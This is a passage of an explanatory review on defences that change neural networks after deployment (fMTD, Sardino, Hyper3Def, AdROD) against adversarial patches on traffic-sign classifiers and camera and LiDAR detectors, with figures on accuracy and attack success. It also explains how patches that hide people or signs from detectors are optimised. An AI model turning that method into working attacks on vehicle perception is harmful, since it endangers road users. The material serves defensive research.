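# Neural networks that change after deployment as a defence against adversarial patches, and their cost in clean accuracy

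## What is an adversarial patch, and why might changing the network defeat it?

An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern that makes a computer vision system miss or misidentify what is in front of its camera. The attacker computes the pattern in advance to fool a neural network they can study, then attaches the print to an object such as a stop sign or a shirt. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) named the idea in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana on a table and passed the picture to an image classifier, a network that gives one label to a whole image. The classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence, but changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence when a small printed sticker was beside the banana. The sticker works in scenes its maker has never seen, so one person can compute it and others can download and print it.

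Later attacks targeted object detectors, the networks that locate objects for driver-assistance systems and surveillance cameras. These attacks usually aim to hide an object from the detector.

One proposed defence is to let the network change on the device while it is in use. A reconfigurable network alters its weights (the numbers learned in training), its numerical precision or which of its parts are active, so that a patch computed for one version is used against a different one.

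### What a detector outputs

A detector covers the image with a dense set of candidate positions and produces a row of numbers for each. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, a paper on a detector that changes from frame to frame, write the row as

b = [x, y, w, h, o, p₁, …, p_C]

The first four numbers give the position, width and height of a rectangular box. The number o is the objectness score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. The remaining numbers are scores for each of C classes, such as "person" or "stop sign". The detector's confidence in the box is o times the largest class score. With an objectness of 0.9 and a stop-sign score of 0.8, the confidence is 0.72. Wu and colleagues discard boxes with confidence below 0.3, so they keep this one. If something lowers the objectness to 0.3, the confidence falls to 0.24 and the sign disappears from the output, even though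 its class score is still 0.8.

A detector usually proposes several boxes for the same object. Most detectors remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes step by step. The procedure keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two 10 × 10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 2, share an area of 80 and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. This exceeds the limit of 0.4 that Wu and colleagues use, so the less confident box would be deleted.

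Some recent detectors omit this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to give one box per object from the start. This change alone should not stop a hiding patch from working, because the patch acts on the confidence score.

### How an attacker makes a patch

Training adjusts a network's weights until the outputs fit the images. A patch attacker freezes the weights and adjusts pixels. Let X be a clean image, P the patch, A a transformation that resizes, turns and places the patch, and M a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The patched image is

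X′ = M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ X

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Under the mask only the patch remains, and outside it the picture stays as it was. The patch's colours may differ from what they cover by any amount. Older adversarial examples were faint changes spread over the whole image.

To hide an object, the attacker looks for the patch that makes a hiding loss as small as possible:

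L_hide = α · L_conf + L_colours

L_conf is large when the detector gives the object a high confidence score, and L_colours penalises colours that look unrealistic or that a printer cannot reproduce. α sets the balance between the two.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, followed this recipe to hide people from the detector YOLOv2 with a square patch about 40 cm wide. They first ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians to find the people, and pasted a patch of random pixels at a fixed spot on each person. Then they ran the detector again, took the highest objectness score in the image, and computed its gradient, which shows how a slight change in each patch pixel would affect the score. They changed the pixels to lower the score and repeated the process. Two penalties kept the colours printable and the transitions between neighbouring pixels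 smooth.

The finished patch cut recall, the share of people found, from 100% to 26.46%. The starting figure is 100% by definition, because the detector's own output on the clean photographs served as the truth. A patch of random noise left recall at 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains only a small part of the effect. A patch optimised against the class score alone did much less than one aimed at objectness, leaving recall at 77.58%. All these figures come from patches pasted in digitally. The team also tried a printed version on video, and it generally worked if the person held it in the right place.

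A pattern fitted to a single view is fragile, and a slight change of angle often undoes it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which judges a pattern by its average effect over many random changes of size, angle, light and noise. For a hiding patch the task becomes

P* = arg min over P of { α · E[L_conf(f_θ(X′))] + L_colours(P) }

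where f_θ is the detector with weights θ and E is the average over images X and transformations A. Nobody can compute the full average, so the attacker draws a new sample of transformations at each step and follows the gradient for that sample. Thys and colleagues turned their patch by up to 20 degrees either way and varied its scale, brightness, contrast and noise.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a classifier, with 1,000 images and 1,000 random transformations of each. On average the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also printed a plastic turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A pattern generally has to be stronger to work across a wider range of transformations.

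In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) placed patches in digital reconstructions of real scenes and moved the camera around them. Patches that worked from the view they were built for often failed outside a narrow range of camera positions. A patch that fails on a defended detector may therefore have failed on an undefended one too, so a fair test must report results for both.

### How researchers score attack and defence

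The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images or frames on which the attack achieves its aim. If a camera films a patched stop sign for 200 frames and the detector fails on 150 of them, the ASR is 0.75. If a defence reduces the failures to 40, the ASR falls to 0.20. Definitions of failure differ between papers; Wu and colleagues count a missing sign, a wrong label and a badly placed box as failures.

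Clean accuracy is accuracy on images without an attack. For detectors, the usual measure is mean average precision (mAP), which combines recall with precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. For example, a detector might produce five boxes on a test set with four stop signs. The boxes score as follows, in order of confidence.

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
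|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

*Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the rule for COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 object classes. At each of 101 recall levels from 0 to 1, the scorer takes the detector's highest precision at that recall or above. In the example, that precision is 1.00 for the 51 levels up to 0.50, 0.75 for the next 25, and 0 for the last 25, because the detector never finds the fourth sign. The average is 0.69. If the detector scores 0.51 on persons, the only other class, its mAP is 0.60.

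The result also depends on how well a box must fit to count as correct. mAP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while the stricter COCO figure averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Scores well below the maximum are normal. Jocher and colleagues report that the five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 on COCO.

Evaluating a defence requires both its attack success rate (ASR) and its mean average precision (mAP). A detector that drew boxes everywhere would rarely miss a patched stop sign, so its ASR would be low, but its false alarms would sharply lower its mAP.

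### Defences that leave the weights fixed

Most existing defences leave the detector's weights unchanged after deployment. Adversarial training adds images containing patches to the training data, so that the network learns to find objects despite them. Patch removal locates a suspicious region in the image and blanks or repaints it before detection. Image filtering smooths or compresses the image to weaken the textures that many patches depend on. Certified masking runs the network on many partly covered copies of the image and combines the outputs to guarantee the result against patches up to a stated size.

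Some defences work well against patches that were not designed to beat them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences across eleven detectors in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Under attack and without a defence, average precision for detecting people was 30.74 out of 100. The best defence, which uses a generative model to locate the patch, raised it to 76.53. Adaptive attackers, who know the defence and optimise the patch against it, substantially bypassed the existing defences, although those with complex or random components held up relatively well.

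A defender must decide how much to assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's internals, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker works without the internals; *PatchCleanser* (2021), itself a certified defence for classifiers, mentions one such patch attack that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, from cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the secret key. A fixed filter has no such key. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) objects that most defences against adversarial images fall short of this standard because they depend on the attacker not knowing the method.

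When a network changes at random, the random numbers that determine its current weights can be kept secret from an attacker. Wu and colleagues therefore let their strongest attacker know everything about the defence except those numbers.

### Why new weights might spoil an old patch

The formula for P* contains the weights θ, so an attacker who solves it finds a good patch for those weights. The attacker cannot revise the patch once it is on the sign, an assumption that Yuan and Zhang also make. If the passing car runs different weights θ′, the patch may no longer push the confidence below the threshold.

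How often a patch still fools a changed network depends on transferability, the degree to which a patch computed on one network also fools another. The early evidence is mixed. Thys and colleagues found that their patches transferred poorly from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different architecture. Song and colleagues found that adversarial images computed against one classifier fooled newly trained ones with a probability of 7% to 17%. Those images had faint changes spread over many pixels, so the range may not apply to patches or to detectors. However, Brown and colleagues optimised one patch on four classifiers together and found that it was far more effective on a fifth, unused classifier than a picture of a real toaster.

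Networks that do the same job evidently share something that a patch can exploit. This matters for the defence because the changed versions of a detector usually come from one base detector, the fixed model originally shipped. They share its architecture and much of what it learned, and are probably more similar to one another than YOLOv2 is to Faster R-CNN. The defender could make them less alike, but every version must still recognise a stop sign, and a version that differs too much from the base detector may lose clean accuracy.

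### Moving target defence

Security engineers call the general strategy moving target defence. The defender keeps changing the system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. The *moving target defense* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds that the changes should shorten the attacker's window of opportunity and make probing harder. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) compares the strategy to the shell game, in which a player must guess which cup hides the pea after the operator has moved the cups.

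The strategy comes from computer networks, where a defender might keep changing the addresses of machines. Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, sort such schemes by what changes, when and how. They insist that the changes be random, because an attacker with enough time can learn to predict a regular pattern. The parallel with vision is imperfect, because a patch made for old weights may still partly work, while traffic sent to an old address misses its target entirely. But an attacker with a printed patch has to print a new one before trying again, whereas an intruder on a computer network can keep probing.

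Song and colleagues explain that a static detector helps attackers because a manufacturer installs the same network in every product and leaves it unchanged until the next software upgrade. An attacker can buy one product, extract the network from its memory, study it at leisure and produce a patch that threatens all the others. Giving each product different secret weights would make such a patch less effective, even if those weights never changed. Changing them over time adds protection if an attacker steals them, because the stolen version soon stops being useful.

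The number of possible versions also matters. In what Song and colleagues call a weak form of moving target defence, the system picks at random from a few networks, say three to six, that the attacker also has. The attacker can look for one pattern that fools them all. Producing new networks on the device is the stronger form, though an attacker may still try to optimise a pattern over many imitations of them, much as EOT averages over many views.

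Researchers have changed deployed networks in three ways. The first is to generate new weights. AdROD, for example, uses a hypernetwork (a network that outputs the weights of another network) to turn random noise into modifications of a base detector. The second is to prepare several versions in advance and switch among them, such as copies of one network that calculate at different numerical precision. The choice can be random, but there are finitely many versions and an attacker may have all of them. The third is to make the weights depend on the input image, so that different images go through different calculations. If this process uses no random numbers, it has no key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and an attacker with a copy of the network can work out which weights a patched image will produce.

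## How did image classifiers first renew themselves after deployment?

Defences that generate new weights on the device began with image classifiers. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore led the work on two such systems. fMTD (2019), short for fork moving target defence, retrains its networks while the device is idle. Sardino (2022) produces new networks for every camera frame. Both systems label small images, such as pictures of traffic signs, that a detector has already cropped from the scene.

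### Retraining copies of the factory network

Song and colleagues designed fMTD for an attacker who has stolen the factory network and its training images and knows how the defence works. The attacker lacks only the random numbers the device draws.

The device uses those numbers to make fork models, which are altered copies of the base network. It begins by adding a random amount to every weight. For a weight matrix M, it draws each amount uniformly from the range

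[w · min(M), w · max(M)]

where min(M) and max(M) are the smallest and largest weights in the matrix and w sets the strength of the change. If the weights run from −0.4 to 0.6 and w is 0.2, each weight moves by somewhere between −0.08 and +0.12. Random changes can spoil what the network has learned, so the device then retrains the copy on the original training images. It stops when accuracy on a separate validation set has not risen for five epochs (passes through the training data), and keeps the best version.

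Starting from the factory network shortens training. On traffic signs, a copy with w = 0.1 needed 12 epochs, compared with 22 for a network trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the copy needed 11 epochs, compared with 44. A larger w makes the forks differ more but lengthens the retraining, to 18 epochs on CIFAR-10 at w = 0.3. Retraining might pull a fork back towards the factory network. Song and colleagues thought a fork was very unlikely to return to it exactly if w is large enough, but they called the forks only a "quasi-secret" because the attacker knows the starting point and the procedure.

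Making 20 forks of a traffic-sign classifier took about 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer for running neural networks in machines. In the conference version, Song and colleagues also made 20 forks of a hand-sign classifier in 51 minutes on the weaker Jetson Nano. An electric car could make new forks while charging overnight and replace its oldest ones first. It would have to store the whole training set, which is 34,799 images for the traffic signs.

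### Voting and checking for disagreement

The team first measured how well one new network would do alone. They attacked the base network with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change to an image that produces a wrong label. Every attack image fooled the base network. They then trained a new network with the same architecture and tested it on the same attack images. The transfer rates of 7% to 17% mentioned earlier come from this test. They were lowest for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and traffic signs, and highest for CIFAR-10 photographs.

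A single new network therefore stops most of these attacks, but it gives no warning when one succeeds. To provide one, the team trained 20 new networks for each set of images and compared their answers on 570 attack images. The networks gave differing answers on 51% of the images. They all gave the same answer on the other 49%, and that answer was correct 99.5% of the time. Fooled networks also tended to give various wrong labels instead of the one the attacker wanted.

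fMTD turns these observations into two rules. The consistency check treats an image as clean if more than a share T of the forks agree on its label, and otherwise flags it as an attack. The default, T = 1, flags any disagreement at all. The majority vote takes the most common label as the answer. Suppose that 14 of 20 forks read a sign as "speed limit 30", four as "turn left" and two as "school zone". The vote gives "speed limit 30". Agreement is 70%, so the system flags the image if T is 0.8 and accepts it if T is 0.6.

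Voting helps only if the networks make different mistakes. If an attack fools each of three networks with probability p, independently, it fools at least two of them with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.07 this is about 0.014, a fivefold improvement. If the three networks always fail on the same images, the probability stays at 0.07. Even if they fail independently, voting does not help once p exceeds 0.5, because adding voters then makes a wrong majority more likely, provided the fooled networks output the same wrong label. An attacker can therefore beat the vote by raising p or by finding a weakness that the networks share.

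### What fMTD achieved, and what it cost

The vote did not reduce accuracy on clean images. Twenty forks voting together correctly labelled about 97% of the traffic signs in the test images, while the base network alone scored 96.64% on the validation images. The small gain is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of images.

fMTD correctly labelled 98% of the Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10 with w = 0.3, and the same share on traffic signs with w = 0.5. It did worse on the digits. Song and colleagues attributed this to the attack's larger changes to the digit images. The average distance between the clean and altered images was 1.9 for the digits and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. Networks trained from scratch resisted nearly all of the digit attacks but needed more training.

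These results come from fMTD acting alone. In a second mode, the system hands each flagged image to a person, who the researchers assume is always right. The defence rate for traffic signs then approached 100%, but the person would have to check the 4% of clean images flagged by mistake. Adding a person made a larger difference on the hand-sign test, where fMTD defeated 81.3% of attacks alone and 100% with a person. A driver may not be able to answer in time, so the results for fMTD alone are the safer guide for a vehicle.

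Each fork that runs also takes time. Running all 20 at once on the Xavier board was at most 1.45 times faster than running them one after another, because a small graphics processor soon runs out of capacity. In the conference version's example, a camera collects 20 images at 120 frames per second, which takes 167 ms. Classifying them takes another 86 ms, so the last answer arrives after 253 ms, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled about 3.5 metres.

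Song and colleagues used early stopping to save time. The device runs three randomly chosen forks and stops if enough of them agree. If not, it adds one fork at a time until agreement is high enough or all 20 have run. With an agreement threshold of 50%, it ran 3.08 forks on average and took about a fifth of the time needed to run all 20. With a threshold of 100%, it ran 8.37 forks on average and took about half the time, since a single disagreement forces it to run all 20. Early stopping lowered clean accuracy by about 0.1% and, at a false-alarm rate of 4%, lowered the defence rate by 2.2%.

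The saving shrinks during an attack because the forks disagree about attack images. In their conference talk, Song and colleagues reported an average of 12 forks per image under attack.

### An attacker who makes forks too

The results so far come from attacks on the base network alone. An attacker who has the factory network and the training images can also make forks and look for a change to an image that fools all of them. Song, Yan and Tan (2021) tested this in *DeepMTD*, a longer study of the same system, by adding up the attack losses of 20 imitation forks and searching for a small change that lowered the total.

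Fooling a majority of the 20 forks was harder than fooling one network. The resulting images succeeded only 50% to 57% of the time, but they transferred much better to a new network outside the set.

| Test images | Attack built on the base network: success on a new network | Attack built on 20 forks: success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 6.72% | 38% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 17.3% | 52% |
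| Traffic signs | 7.17% | 51% |

For traffic signs, p in the voting formula rose from 0.07 to 0.51. The consistency check still caught 94 of the 100 attack images when the device used 20 forks with w = 0.3. The forks all agreed on the other six but classified only one correctly. Against the simpler attack, they had always been correct when they all agreed.

The 94% also depends on flagging every disagreement, which causes more false alarms. When Song and colleagues lowered the threshold until only about 2% of clean signs raised an alarm, fMTD defeated 72% of the attacks built on forks and 98.9% of those built on the base network. Both figures assume the perfect human's help. Training the networks from scratch raised the 72% to 99%, with 4% false alarms. The weakness therefore seems to come largely from the forks' similarity to one another.

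The same study tested a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that an attacker can add to many different images. It fooled the traffic-sign network it was made for in 38% of cases and a new network in 37%, so changing the weights of one network gave almost no protection. The full system did better because it could flag disagreement and ask the human. It defeated 84% of these attacks while raising false alarms on 5% of clean images.

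Like an adversarial patch, a universal perturbation cannot depend on the peculiarities of a single image. It has to exploit something more general, which separately trained networks may well share.

### Sardino's hypernetwork

fMTD's forks stay in use for hours, which gives an attacker time to steal them. Song, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Sardino*, replaced retraining with a hypernetwork, which outputs a classifier's weights directly. The system's name is Esperanto for sardine, after the way a school of sardines confuses a predator by changing shape.

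The classifier that Sardino generates is small, with two layers of image filters and one final layer that produces the class scores. The hypernetwork makes its weights in three steps:

1. It draws 256 random numbers, z, from a normal distribution.
2. An encoder E turns them into three codes of 64 numbers, one code for each layer of the classifier.
3. Three generators, together called G, expand each code into the full set of weights for its layer.

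The hypernetwork computes the classifier's weights as θ = G(E(z)). A new z gives a new classifier without any training on the device. The manufacturer trains the hypernetwork once, so the car needs no training images.

Sardino's hypernetwork generated 100 classifiers in about 10 ms on the Xavier board, or 0.1 ms each. fMTD took 45 minutes to produce 20 forks, or 135 seconds each, so the hypernetwork is about 1.35 million times faster per network. Sardino can therefore generate a new ensemble for every frame.

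The method scales poorly to larger networks. The classifier's second layer has 25,600 weights, from 32 filters that each span 5 × 5 pixels and 32 channels. The last step of that layer's generator maps 64 numbers to 25,600 outputs, which alone takes about 1.6 million weights. At the same ratio, a detector with 20 million weights would need a hypernetwork with more than a billion. For object detectors, Wu and colleagues instead generate compact low-rank updates to a base detector.

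### Training for accuracy, variety and resistance

A hypernetwork trained only for accuracy might produce the same accurate classifier whatever random input it receives. Song and colleagues used three losses to prevent this and to prepare the classifiers for attack.

The classification loss, J₁, is the usual penalty for wrong labels:

J₁ = L(f(x; θ), y)

Here f(x; θ) is the generated classifier's output for image x, y is the correct label, and L is cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier assigns the correct label a low probability.

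The diversity loss, J₂, rewards variation among the generated weights:

J₂ = exp(−Var(θ))

Var(θ) is the average variance of each weight over a batch of generated classifiers. If the classifiers are identical, the variance is 0 and J₂ is 1. As their weights vary more, J₂ falls towards 0. The exponential keeps the loss bounded, since the variance could grow without limit.

In a test on handwritten digits, this loss made the weights more varied, but varied weights do not guarantee varied mistakes. For example, swapping two filters in a layer, along with their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. Counting how often the classifiers disagree on attack images would measure the variety of their mistakes more directly.

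The adversarial loss, J₃, belongs to a second network, which plays the attacker during training. It turns random numbers into a change δ, adds δ to a clean image to get x′, and tries to minimise

J₃ = F(x′)_y − max F(x′)_i + ‖δ‖₂

where F gives the classifier's raw class scores, the maximum runs over the wrong classes i, and ‖δ‖₂ is the size of the change. Suppose that the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3 after a change of size 0.5. J₃ is then 2.5. If a change of size 0.8 moves the scores to 2 and 4, J₃ drops to −1.2 and the classifier makes a mistake.

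The two networks train together. The attack network lowers J₃ while the hypernetwork lowers J₁ + J₂, with attacked images included in J₁. Song and colleagues avoided training against any named attack method, because doing so usually improves resistance only to that method. But J₃ penalises large changes to the image, so the hypernetwork is trained mainly on faint changes and never on a bold printed pattern.

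### Choosing how many networks to run

Larger ensembles detect attacks better but take longer, so Sardino chooses the number of networks, N, afresh for each image. If the camera delivers r frames per second, the detector takes t_d seconds on a frame, and the frame contains k signs, the time available for each sign is

(1/r − t_d) / k

At 25 frames per second, each frame has 40 ms. If the detector takes 18 ms and finds two signs, 11 ms remain for each sign.

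A planner then uses a decision tree, a set of learned if–then rules, to estimate how long ensembles of different sizes would take. The tree's inputs are the ensemble size N, how busy the graphics processor has been over the last 100 ms and how much power it has drawn. The planner picks the largest N that should finish in time, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 100, because ensembles above 100 often ran out of memory.

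The team installed the system behind a car's windscreen and drove it along busy roads in Singapore. To make the test harder, they had it process every object the detector found, up to nine in one frame. Average processing times were 33.0, 40.4 and 50.5 ms, close to the targets of 33, 41.7 and 50 ms. The deadlines are soft, so single frames can overrun. In a bench test with high-resolution frames and a 33 ms deadline, the detector alone took more than 33 ms, and the system missed the deadline every time.

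The planner maintains the frame rate by using a smaller ensemble for each sign when more signs appear, so protection is weakest in crowded scenes.

### Accuracy and resistance in Sardino

Generating classifiers quickly did not reduce their accuracy much. The researchers tested 100,000 generated classifiers on German traffic signs. These classifiers scored between 94.6% and 96.9%, while a conventionally trained network of the same kind scored 96.6%. A majority vote among 100 generated classifiers did 0.5% better than the conventional network.

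Nobody checks an individual classifier before it is used, though. Song and colleagues suggested first testing each new ensemble on stored images, but this takes 7.2 seconds for 100 classifiers, which is too slow to allow a new ensemble for every frame. They also suggested saving the random numbers, which would take 5.5 MB per hour, so that investigators could recreate the exact networks after an accident.

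Sardino uses the same consistency check as fMTD and passes flagged images to a person, who the researchers again assume is always right. They first tested it against an attacker who had obtained the ensemble in use, which made the ensemble in effect static. This attacker succeeded 52% of the time when the system raised false alarms on 1.1% of clean images, and 37% of the time when it raised them on 5.2%. Running many networks is therefore a weak defence if the attacker has copies of them.

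In the next test, the attacker had the hypernetwork but not the random numbers, and so generated a surrogate ensemble and optimised images against it. Sardino defeated a much larger share of these attacks than the 48% and 63% it defeated when the attacker had stolen the ensemble itself. Keeping the current weights secret helped, at least against the faint image changes used in this test.

The only test with patches used a weaker attacker, who had only the training images. This attacker trained one stand-in network and computed four attacks on it. One was the fast gradient sign method, which makes a small change to the whole image in a single step. The others were the Carlini–Wagner method, a universal perturbation and an adversarial patch of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced. The table compares each attack's success on the stand-in with its success on Sardino at a false-alarm rate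 of about 2%.

| Attack | Success on the stand-in network | Success on Sardino | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 97.4% | 3.7% | 96% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 2.5% | 98% |
| Universal perturbation | 45% | 8.5% | 81% |
| Adversarial patch | 33.1% | 11.8% | 64% |

Song and colleagues report the third column as defence rates (the share of attacks that failed) of 96.3%, 97.5%, 91.5% and 88.2%. The patch was the most successful of the four attacks on Sardino, although it was the least successful on the stand-in. It failed on 66.9% of images even with no defence, so Sardino accounts for only part of the 88.2% defence rate against patches. If both figures cover the same images, Sardino stopped about two thirds of the patch attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with nearly all of the faint attacks made for single images.

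### Why this says little about patches on detectors

Almost all the attacks on fMTD and Sardino made faint changes across a small cropped picture, often only 32 × 32 pixels. The Carlini–Wagner images in fMTD's tests were changed just enough to get a wrong label, so a network with slightly different weights can easily classify them correctly. A patch maker can use any colours and keep optimising until the detector's confidence is far below its threshold, which leaves a margin for changes in the weights.

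The fMTD team's own measurements point the same way. On CIFAR-10, attacks transferred more often as the changes grew larger.

Song and colleagues argued that Sardino would protect at least as well in the real world as in their laboratory tests, because their simulated attacker could alter every pixel exactly. The argument is reasonable for printing errors and camera noise, but it does not cover a stronger patch. Their patch fooled an undefended classifier on only a third of images, whereas the patch by Thys and colleagues hid nearly three quarters of the people from YOLOv2. They also did not report testing a patch optimised against an ensemble of generated classifiers, which an attacker who had the hypernetwork would probably try.

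The voting rules also require each network to give one label per picture. A detector returns a list of boxes, whose number and positions may differ between networks. If a patch hides a stop sign from every network, none of them reports a sign and the consistency check misses the attack. If six of 20 networks find the sign, the system needs a rule for deciding whether it is real, and a lenient rule will allow false detections on clean images.

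Both systems protect only the classifier. The fMTD team assumed that object detection works normally. Sardino's road test used a YOLOv3 detector with fixed weights, and a patch that hid a sign from it would have left Sardino with nothing to classify. Song and colleagues recognised that the detector could also be attacked. They proposed renewing it in the same way and dividing the time in each frame between the detector and the classifier, but they did not test this.

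## How can an object detector be changed at every frame?

Changing a detector is harder than changing a classifier because detectors are much larger. In *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) say that the largest networks generated by earlier hypernetworks had about one million weights. The kind of detector they wanted to protect often has more than five million.

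Wu and colleagues calculated how large a standard hypernetwork would have to be for YOLO, a family of fast camera detectors. It needs 67 times as many parameters as YOLO-nano, 88 times as many as YOLO-small and 84 times as many as YOLO-medium. For YOLO-small, this means 635 million parameters to generate a detector with about 7 million. Hypernetworks of this size use a lot of memory and train poorly.

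Most of a hypernetwork's parameters are in its final output matrices, as *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks* (2020) explains. In Sardino, these matrices have 64 parameters for each generated weight, and the ratios for YOLO are of the same order. Wider detectors need much larger hypernetworks, because doubling the units in every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights to generate. *Bayesian Hypernetworks* (2017) concluded that a large target network would need an impractically large hypernetwork.

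One remedy is to reuse the output layer. The designer divides the detector's weights into equal chunks, and the hypernetwork produces one chunk at a time from a short learned code that identifies it. *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) lists this among several strategies and notes that some generated weights may go unused if the chunks do not fit the layers. The hypernetwork still grows with its target because each chunk needs its own code, as *Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (2026) points out. Suppose that there are N weights in chunks of c, that each code has e numbers, and that the last hidden layer has o numbers. The parts that grow then have about

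(N/c) · e + o · c

parameters. Larger chunks need fewer codes but a larger output layer. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, and it is then 2√(N · o · e). For 7.2 million weights, with o and e both 64, this is only about 340,000 parameters. Such a small hypernetwork might be unable to produce accurate and varied detectors, but the approach seems worth testing. Wu and colleagues compared their own design only with the standard hypernetwork.

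### Hyper3Def: generating some of the layers

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by generating only part of the detector. Their system, Hyper3Def, protects detectors that find vehicles using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. The attacker adds points to this cloud by placing objects such as sheets of cardboard near a car or by firing a laser at the sensor, not by using printed patches. The extra points can make the detector miss a real car or report one that does not exist.

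The detector, PointPillars, has an encoder, three groups of convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across their input) and an output head. The hypernetwork takes 256 random numbers and generates new weights for two layers in each group. All the other layers keep their original weights.

The researchers chose these layers by experiment, using attacks computed on the original detector. Changing only the output head stopped 8% of the attacks that had previously worked. Changing one layer in each group stopped 41%, and changing two stopped 93%. With three layers in each group, the hypernetwork had to generate more than half of the detector's weights, and its training no longer converged easily. Changing early layers was more effective than changing late ones. Changing three layers in the first group stopped 39% of attacks, compared with 17% in the last group.

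Two features of the training encourage variety. Each generated detector receives its own randomly altered copy of the training scene, for example one that the system has rotated or flipped. The loss also includes a similarity term:

L_sim = average over all pairs of exp(cos(θ_m, θ_n))

Here θ_m and θ_n are the weight vectors of two generated detectors. Each pair adds 2.72 if the vectors point in the same direction (cosine 1) and 1 if they are perpendicular (cosine 0).

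Detectors with different weights can still make the same mistakes, so Xu and colleagues also compared the vehicles that different detectors missed in 154 clean scenes. For each pair of detectors, they divided the number of vehicles that both missed by the number that at least one missed. The average was 0.43 for generated detectors and 0.36 for detectors trained separately from scratch, so the generated detectors shared somewhat more of their misses. However, generating four detectors took 1.2 ms on a desktop computer, while training a single detector took about ten hours.

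Hyper3Def runs four generated detectors and groups the vehicle boxes whose centres lie within about 0.9 metres of each other. It discards any group with only one box and averages the boxes in each remaining group. If the original detector has also found a vehicle there, its box replaces the average, because the original detector places boxes more accurately. This replacement raised average precision on clean scenes from 73.3% to 83.0%, close to the 83.4% of the original detector alone.

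The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, depending on what the attacker had obtained.

| Attack | No defence | Attacker has the original detector | Attacker has one old generated detector | Attacker has the original detector and the hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that hide a car | 64.9% | 5.2% | 9.2% | 14.3% |
| Laser that hides a car | 69.5% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Laser that creates a car | 65.6% | 4.2% | 17.3% | 24.2% |

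An attacker with the hypernetwork optimised the attack against a surrogate ensemble, which was the most successful approach in every row. For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained four detectors from scratch and never changed them. Attackers with copies of these detectors succeeded 45% to 56% of the time. Running four fixed detectors helped far less, so much of the protection came from changing the detectors.

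Hyper3Def also worked on a real car with two sheets of cardboard on tripods beside it. The test used an improved version, Hyper3Def+, which runs the ensemble only when it detects a possible attack. This version found the car at eight of the 11 sensor positions where the attack had worked. On a vehicle driven by a third party, it did so at all six. These are small numbers, and the protection was weaker for smaller objects. In preliminary tests of the basic system, the laser attack that hides pedestrians succeeded 30% of the time with the defence and 40% without it.

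To decide when to run the ensemble, Hyper3Def+ generates a few extra layers at random, feeds them all the same intermediate data from the original detector, and checks whether their outputs disagree. The researchers trained this attack detector on pairs of clean and attacked scenes, so it may depend on the kinds of attack in those scenes. On an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots, this check reduced the time per clean scene from 248 ms to 132 ms, compared with 80 ms for the undefended detector.

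Wu and colleagues doubted that this method would be enough for cameras. The LiDAR attacks add a few stray points and leave most of the car's shape intact. A patch on a stop sign covers part of the sign and corrupts the visual features that every version of the detector relies on.

### AdROD: adding small updates to a trained detector

AdROD keeps the weights of the base detector and generates updates to them. The technique comes from *LoRA* (2021), a method for adapting large language models. LoRA freezes the trained weights, learns two thin matrices for each chosen layer, and adds their product to that layer's weights. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, this reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000.

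For a layer with weight matrix Θ, AdROD computes

Θ′ = Θ + BA

If Θ has b rows and a columns, then B has b rows and r columns, and A has r rows and a columns. The number r is the rank of the update. A tiny example with r = 1 shows how this works:

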